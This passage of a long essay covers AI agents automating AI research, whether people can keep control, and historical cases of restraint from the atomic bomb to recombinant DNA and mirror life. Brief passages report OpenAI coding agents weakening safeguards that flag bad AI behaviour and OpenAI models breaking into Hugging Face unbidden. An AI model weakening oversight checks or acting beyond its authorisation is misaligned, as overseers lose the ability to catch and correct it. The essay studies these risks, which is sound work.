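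OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

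Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those choices may have changed. Such a change could raise agents' overall success rate even if they got no better at either kind of work. For example, if agents did only those two kinds of work and monitoring grew from a fifth of their tasks to half, their overall success rate would rise from 36 to 52 per cent.

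OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, from September, gives a better idea of what people still do. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using the research group Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks that make up a frontier developer's research. High-level planning was a minimal share of that output. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system. Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

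The September report also describes a loss similar to that of the freight checkers. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting, so attendance fell and one team stopped its sessions. The decision was sensible and the loss trivial, but researchers had one fewer place to get help from a person. In November, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep their agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents would already be hard to give up.

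Some checking is passing to AI as well. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that AI researchers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code. Checking may also be weak in universities. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), Eisty analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described a task they had done with AI. More than half ran the code to see whether it worked, but few had another person review it. This doesn't prove that review has declined, since academics may never have reviewed much code. Review is clearly needed at OpenAI, which reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

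### Faster progress, but little open-ended research

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast the company's models are improving. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed, then without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

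The index covers tasks with clear instructions and answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

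In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic crossed its own threshold without noticing, which is easy to do when change is gradual. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so missing a threshold may become even easier.

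Most tests of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a harder trial, in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the two papers' authors graded the results and rejected them. Two papers are a very small sample, though the result agrees with what METR found at Anthropic.

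AI does much of the labour of AI research and speeds it up, while people still choose what to study and judge the results. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that producing more code need not produce equally more research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job takes 56 per cent as long, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. The remaining work now fills 89 per cent of the researcher's day, so a company that wants to go faster has to automate that next. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that whoever automates AI research first stands to gain a decisive advantage, which is a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

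### Can people keep control?

Shareholders can require people to approve every important decision, and can replace a board that disobeys, but this power is of little use if competition leaves only one way to run a firm and stay in business. The freight brokers' owners were also free to insist on checks, and those who did lost their companies. Monopolies and governments have more freedom because no rival can quickly undercut them.

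Voters are better placed than owners because a law can bind every firm at once. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws and the state stops needing what citizens supply. The comparison with oil states only partly supports them. Norway has earned large oil revenues for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. Pensioners are also a difficult case for the theory, since they do little paid work but governments avoid offending them because they vote. But pensioners may also be protected because they live among workers who expect to retire, and because the government's officials and soldiers are human. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if almost no one worked.

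New jobs might replace those AI takes over. Machines have taken over many jobs in the past hundred years, yet American workers still receive about the same share of output. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines did narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI that could do nearly every mental task could do the new jobs too. Their argument is about future systems, and the agents' failure in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that AI researchers, at least, still have work to move to.

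Another objection is that slow change gives people time to notice harm and correct it, as they eventually did with lead and CFCs. But people need power to correct harm, and they would be losing that power. Parents and doctors could press for unleaded petrol partly because governments needed their votes and taxes. A growing economy could also hide the loss for years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) supports the objection by pointing out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because millions of people who lost their jobs would want to interrupt that progress, and at first they could still vote and strike. But they are more likely to act if the loss is sudden and visible, so a slow loss may be harder to resist.

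AI might protect people. If alignment succeeds, they could ask their own AI systems where a policy would lead and have those systems negotiate for them. The brokers' systems could have drafted an industry agreement to keep the checks and then monitored compliance. This is probably the best of the objections, because the brokers face a collective action problem, and such problems are easier to solve when negotiation and monitoring take little effort. But a system aligned with a broker serves the broker, not the drivers, and the richest people would have the best advocates. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its user is not enough, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

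### Telling the accounts apart

Rising wages fit both accounts, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task. The share of output that goes to workers is more informative. It should stay near 60 per cent if new work keeps appearing, whereas a long fall during strong growth would support Kulveit and colleagues. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.

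It would also help to know whether firms that keep human review can survive where no law requires it. If enough customers will pay extra for a person's judgement, the freight example is too pessimistic. Researchers could also compare governments that come to depend on taxes from AI companies with similar governments that do not. If the dependent governments begin to neglect schools or restrict protest, the comparison with oil states is stronger than Norway's example would imply.

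The most direct evidence would come from institutions that try to reverse these decisions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which shows that its managers could still stop a particular piece of work. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model, and computing use by such models fell by 59 per cent in a week. But researchers used the freed machines for other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

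If AI agents learn to choose well what research to work on and companies still leave that choice to people, that would show that owners can keep control even when competition gives them a reason to give it up. Companies have not yet faced this test, because their agents are still poor at open-ended research.

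## The atomic bomb, a danger foreseen by its builders

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to decide whether to carry on after their main reason for building it was gone. People in AI often compare themselves with these physicists. In his 2015 email, Altman borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the bomb. The physicists' letters, telegrams and testimony are now public, so we can see what they foresaw, when they could have stopped and why they did not.

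### From moonshine to a chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on 25 years of research into turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal Nature, he warned that hopes of getting power from this work were "the merest moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time, because physicists used far more energy firing particles at atoms than they got back.

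Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was walking through London that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he saw how it could be wrong. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two neutrons, those two could hit two more atoms and release four, then eight, and so on. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb this takes roughly a millionth of a second.

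Szilard feared the consequences of a nuclear chain reaction from the start. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that he patented the idea, the only way he had to control its use, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected that it would seem "premature to take some action until it will be too late", the problem that Collingridge described 45 years later as the control dilemma. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the versions he was then considering, since he had not yet looked at uranium.

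In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Szilard wanted to keep further work secret and approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi to explain. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

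Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard recalled that to Fermi caution meant playing down the possibility because it was unlikely, whereas to him it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. More information about uranium could settle whether a chain reaction was possible, but not how to be cautious before they knew. AI researchers who agree on a 10 per cent risk can also disagree about what caution requires.

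### One laboratory says no

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could find out whether fission releases neutrons. He warned that bombs might follow and said he might send a cable later about keeping results secret. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

By mid-March the Columbia group had found the same thing. The group estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi not to publish. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept a majority vote and asked the journal to hold the papers.

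Szilard and his friends then organised a wider agreement. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it.

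Early in April, Joliot-Curie's team cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported similar results from Washington. This was a misunderstanding, since the Washington group had seen only a harmless side effect of fission. Szilard explained the difference and asked again. Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

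Weart reconstructed Joliot-Curie's reasons from the team's later recollections. He believed in open science. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. If somebody broke it, his team could lose the credit for its discoveries and then the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. And he expected copies of secret papers to reach Germany anyway.

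The French were in something like a stag hunt, in which holding back made sense only if the others did too. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi did write to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard's first letter, but he mentioned his work on fission and said nothing about secrecy. The French therefore learned that they had a competitor but had no reason to think he would hold back.

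On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. As in the unilateralist's curse, one party's decision had undone the restraint of the others, though several of them had agreed to it only reluctantly.

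### Secrecy without restraint

Physicists did keep secrets once they no longer needed their rivals' consent. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In America the government at first left censorship to the physicists. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and suggested paying young scientists extra if they gave up publications that could have established their reputations. By the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journals to send him every paper on fission before printing it.

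One secret may have been especially valuable. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and in 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him. Later that year German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. However, MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a case study by an institute that works on AI risk, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

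This secrecy was a way to win the race, since it slowed Germany and left the Allies free to continue. Szilard had first tried to keep anyone from learning how to make a bomb, and when that failed he helped to make one before Hitler could. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible, and during the war he was chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory.

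### A race with one runner

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reached a similar position. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes Rotblat's account of convincing himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. Rotblat never imagined that the Allies should use theirs, even against Germany. Early in 1944 he went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the project designed its bombs.

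Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Germany mostly gave up on a bomb in 1942, largely for logistical reasons. The Allies did not know this, and their fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and Germany had excellent physicists. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists did not even have a working reactor.

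The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes Rotblat as saying that he had unhappily stayed on the American and British bomb project because the Germans might still find a short cut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned their own project long before, he resigned and returned to England. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

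Rotblat described his colleagues' motives in a 1985 article. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let somebody else decide what to do with the bomb.

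This is one man's memory, forty years later, of people who had chosen differently from him, but other evidence supports it. In 1954 the government held a hearing on whether Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, could be trusted with secrets. In the edited transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theorists, testified that the scientists there started to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. Oppenheimer testified that they had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered.

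The government had its own reasons to continue, since it was still at war with Japan and had spent about two billion dollars. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Carrying on was not necessarily thoughtless, because a person could sincerely believe that the bomb would shorten the war. But fear of a German bomb explains the project's start much better than its continuation. If that fear had been the whole explanation, more than one scientist should have left after the news from Strasbourg.

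### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

Early in the project, physicists considered the possibility that the bomb could kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases more heat, which could make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts this journey in 1943, but 1942 fits better with Bethe's account of the meeting.)

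Bethe worked on the problem and, as he told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, found such a fire "incredibly unlikely". The argument compares two rates. Let *G* be the rate at which fusion heats a volume of air and *L* the rate at which that air loses energy, mainly as radiation from its electrons. The fire can spread only if *G* is greater than *L*, so the air is safe as long as

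*L*/*G* > 1.

In 1946, the year after the first bomb test, Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up a detailed version of the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows, and that all the energy of each reaction stays where it is released. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, but only above 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees.

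A few physicists judged the argument good enough. Bethe soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but he said that Compton never saw the calculations. Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote a history of nuclear planning, found no evidence that the scientists had raised the question with the country's civilian leaders. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no probability to calculate, because igniting the air was "simply impossible". Nautilus doubts that much of Buck's interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

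Bethe was right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but he was more certain than the evidence allowed. Before the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think that scientists could not yet rule ignition out. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements, without telling the experimenters what they were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed, but by then the United States had exploded many bombs.

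When a calculated risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the risk it gives. Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, that one such calculation in 10,000 is seriously wrong, and that the real risk in those cases is 1 per cent. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Weapons scientists did make serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 he and his colleagues had also expected liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, to be easy to ignite when it was very difficult, a mistake that happened to be on the safe side.

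Still, the physicists knew the mechanism, had an inequality to check and could make every assumption worse than reality. AI developers have no comparable way to assess the risk of losing control. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction in the next decade is more than 30,000 times that limit, and the AI industry has continued its work.

### Warnings from inside

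Several builders tried to influence what governments did with the bomb. In 1944 Niels Bohr met Churchill and then Roosevelt. He argued that the Soviet Union would build its own bomb, and that telling Stalin about the project before anyone used the bomb offered the best chance of agreeing on international control. Churchill was hostile. In September Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr did not leak it to the Russians.

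In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, made a similar case in *The Franck Report*, written for the government (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. They expected America's monopoly to last no more than a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the underlying facts, and they thought an arms race was certain without effective international control. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* reprints their conclusions.

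The Chicago scientists also argued, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), that if a nuclear arms race was inevitable, America should delay its start to increase its own lead. The government's Scientific Panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and a fourth physicist, disagreed with them about the demonstration, concluding that no technical display would convince Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him.

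The scientists' forecast was accurate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by spies at Los Alamos, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. But the scientists had lost influence as their predictions became more definite. In 1939 one laboratory in Paris could decide whether to publish a crucial result, while by 1945 the builders could only write to politicians, who already had the bomb or soon would, and could ignore them.

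### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led American officials to consider a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". An atomic bomb works by splitting heavy atoms, while the Super would use an atomic bomb to make hydrogen fuse, with perhaps hundreds of times the effect. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission and was chaired by Oppenheimer, considered the plan that October. All eight members present opposed it, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

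Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted America to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", since adding more hydrogen could make it as large as anyone liked. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that an American Super would not deter them, and that America could respond to an attack just as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. If they were right, the two countries were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because America would lose little by holding back even if the Soviet Union went ahead.

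Fermi and Rabi also condemned the weapon, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors, America could probably detect another country's test and then respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI companies, restraint can last for the same reason, if rivals discover cheating soon enough. The committee was far from pacifist, however, and in the same report it recommended making atomic bombs available for use on the battlefield and studying how to produce more material for them.

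Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after a meeting that lasted a few minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, and his advisers said they could. Teller had made a version of this argument in 1945. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes him as writing that if the weapon was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it". America tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

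In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed America's second weapons laboratory, concluded in 1975 that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a reason to doubt that Stalin would have held back too, but the committee's majority had said that America would be safe even if he did not.

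### "Technically sweet"

At his hearing in April 1954, Oppenheimer explained why the scientists' opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. When you see something that is "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was answering questions about the hydrogen bomb, although people often quote the remark as a confession about Hiroshima. He did add that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. He also said that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that would work. Three days later he said that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", according to Polenberg.

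The remark is strong evidence that an elegant solution can weaken a moral objection. A better design made the Super more likely to exist, which should have made the committee's warning about genocide more urgent. But Oppenheimer was defending his loyalty and had reason to make his opposition sound practical. Time's *National Affairs* reports that when a lawyer confronted him with the committee's statement that the bomb "should never be produced", he said its members had not meant permanent, unqualified opposition. Some of what he said about technical sweetness may have been an attempt to explain away a moral position that had become dangerous to hold.

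### Deterrence or luck?

The builders correctly foresaw the arms race but did not prevent it, and they may have been wrong about how it would end. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the great powers have not fought one another directly in a major war since the early 1950s. Supporters of deterrence think nuclear weapons are much of the reason, because no government could expect to gain from a war that would destroy its own cities. If they are right, the bomb did roughly what Rotblat had hoped, though against a different enemy.

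Others think the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle whether luck was responsible, because even a 1 per cent chance of war every year would have left a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one.

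Deterrence and luck may both have played a part, since deterrence can make leaders more careful and still leave room for accidents. Neither is much comfort to people who build AI. Deterrence worked, if it did, because each government controlled its own weapons and wanted to survive, and past luck is no reason to take another risk of the same size.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear arms race was dangerous because of what people might do with their weapons. A government could store thousands of warheads for decades, and they would do nothing until someone used them. An AI system, by contrast, can act in ways that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Once both sides in the Cold War had the bomb, they could threaten each other into caution, but threats between governments would not restrain an AI system that neither of them controlled.

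The bomb was also much easier to see than AI is. It required uranium, enormous factories and, in practice, test explosions that other countries could detect, which is why Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work without inspectors. Training a frontier model takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can see some of the preparations. But they cannot tell from the building how capable the model is, and a thief can copy the finished model as a file.

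Governments owned the bomb, so Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb by refusing to order it. Frontier AI is built by companies with private money, and a government has to intervene to stop them. State control made stopping simpler, but it also left the decision to people who thought mainly about enemies. Scientists who disagreed had nowhere else to take their work, and secrecy laws kept them from telling the public.

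Hardly anyone could buy what the Manhattan Project made. The committee of 1949 noted that the Super had no known or foreseeable use outside war. Joliot-Curie published partly because he hoped to develop nuclear power commercially, but that market was still years away. AI companies sell their systems while they develop them, and use the income to build the next model. Truman could have refused to build the Super without depriving any customers, whereas a president who stopped frontier AI would be taking away something that people already use at work and that investors have paid for.

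## Cases in which scientists and governments held back

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who led the best-known survey of AI researchers, listed technologies that societies have delayed or given up even though somebody stood to gain from them. They include human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and, in many countries, nuclear power. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators did not allow human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Grace was disputing a common belief, which the history of the hydrogen bomb seems to support, that if people can build something, somebody will. Many people who feared AI thought that slowing it was hopeless because the incentives to build it were too strong.

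Grace's examples show that people don't always build what they can. They are weaker evidence that people can deliberately hold back from something dangerous, because public disgust, high costs and cautious officials stopped many of these technologies without anyone foreseeing a catastrophe. Biology offers closer comparisons. Since about 1970, biologists and governments have several times agreed to hold back from work they thought dangerous, and some kept their word better than others.

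### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put off the experiment.

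By 1974 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to use. That April Berg met Baltimore and a few other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July they published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards. One kind used DNA from animal tumour viruses, and the other could make bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed".

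Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares the letter with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to stop publishing research on fission. Berg probably succeeded where Szilard had failed because of who was asking. The French physicists heard from two refugees with little standing, whereas the signers of Berg's letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the most useful version of the technique. Cohen and Boyer were giving up part of their own lead, so other laboratories had less reason to suspect a trick. The signers were also asking for a short delay, in peacetime.

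In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required more containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous microbes. Their guidelines became the model for those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The NIH began to relax its rules within a few years, after many experiments had done no harm.

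Biologists held back from some experiments for about seven months, and most of them wanted to find a safe way to continue. They also gave up fairly little by waiting. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledges that the technique had no practical application yet, although it was expected to have important ones.

Critics object that the scientists who wanted to do the research also wrote the rules for it. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but nobody represented the people living near the laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had examined the risks. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.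 Its decision suggests that a more open conference might have reached similar rules, but the residents still had a fair claim to be consulted.

The conference also ignored commercial interests, which were already emerging. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that eventually earned more than $200 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach endangered nobody, but it happened when a valuable product was close.

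### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are chiral, or handed. Like gloves, they can exist in two mirror-image forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that living things use almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule but, on its own, would work just like an ordinary one. Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but scientists might one day assemble one from parts.

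Some scientists wanted to build mirror cells out of curiosity, and others hoped to make medicines. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror molecules, so drugs made of them could last longer. Mirror bacteria might produce such drugs cheaply. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

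The property that makes mirror drugs last could make a mirror bacterium deadly. Bacteria often get into the body through small cuts or leaks in the gut, and the immune system normally kills them. It recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might barely respond to reversed ones. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics would not fit their targets. A mirror bacterium would struggle to use some ordinary food, but *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version could too.

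In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Most of them had at first doubted the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows that they would be safe.

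The group also rejected the solution biologists had adopted at Asilomar. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and somebody else could fairly easily remove the safeguard. With recombinant DNA, researchers could start with harmless experiments and relax the rules as they learned, but the first mirror bacterium to escape might be impossible to stop.

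The benefits looked small compared with this danger. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without any mirror organism, and Adamala and colleagues want that work to continue. Without mirror bacteria, certain drugs might therefore cost more to make, but chemists could still make them.

Scientists responded quickly. Two members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, 50 years after biologists met at Asilomar to restart recombinant DNA research, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement there against creating mirror life without convincing evidence of safety. Several American funders have said they will not fund such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology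 to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

Governments have moved more slowly. In the summer of 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror life as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. Researchers who break the policy can lose federal money, but Congress would have to pass a law to limit privately funded work. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) that no government has yet banned mirror life by law and that scientists are divided over the new funding ban.

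Countries have begun to discuss common rules. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which has four chairs, including one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is drafting recommendations. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This is the opposite of the usual advice about AI and China. Such a promise makes sense if a mirror bacterium would be as dangerous to its makers as to anyone else, because a country then gains nothing by having one first.

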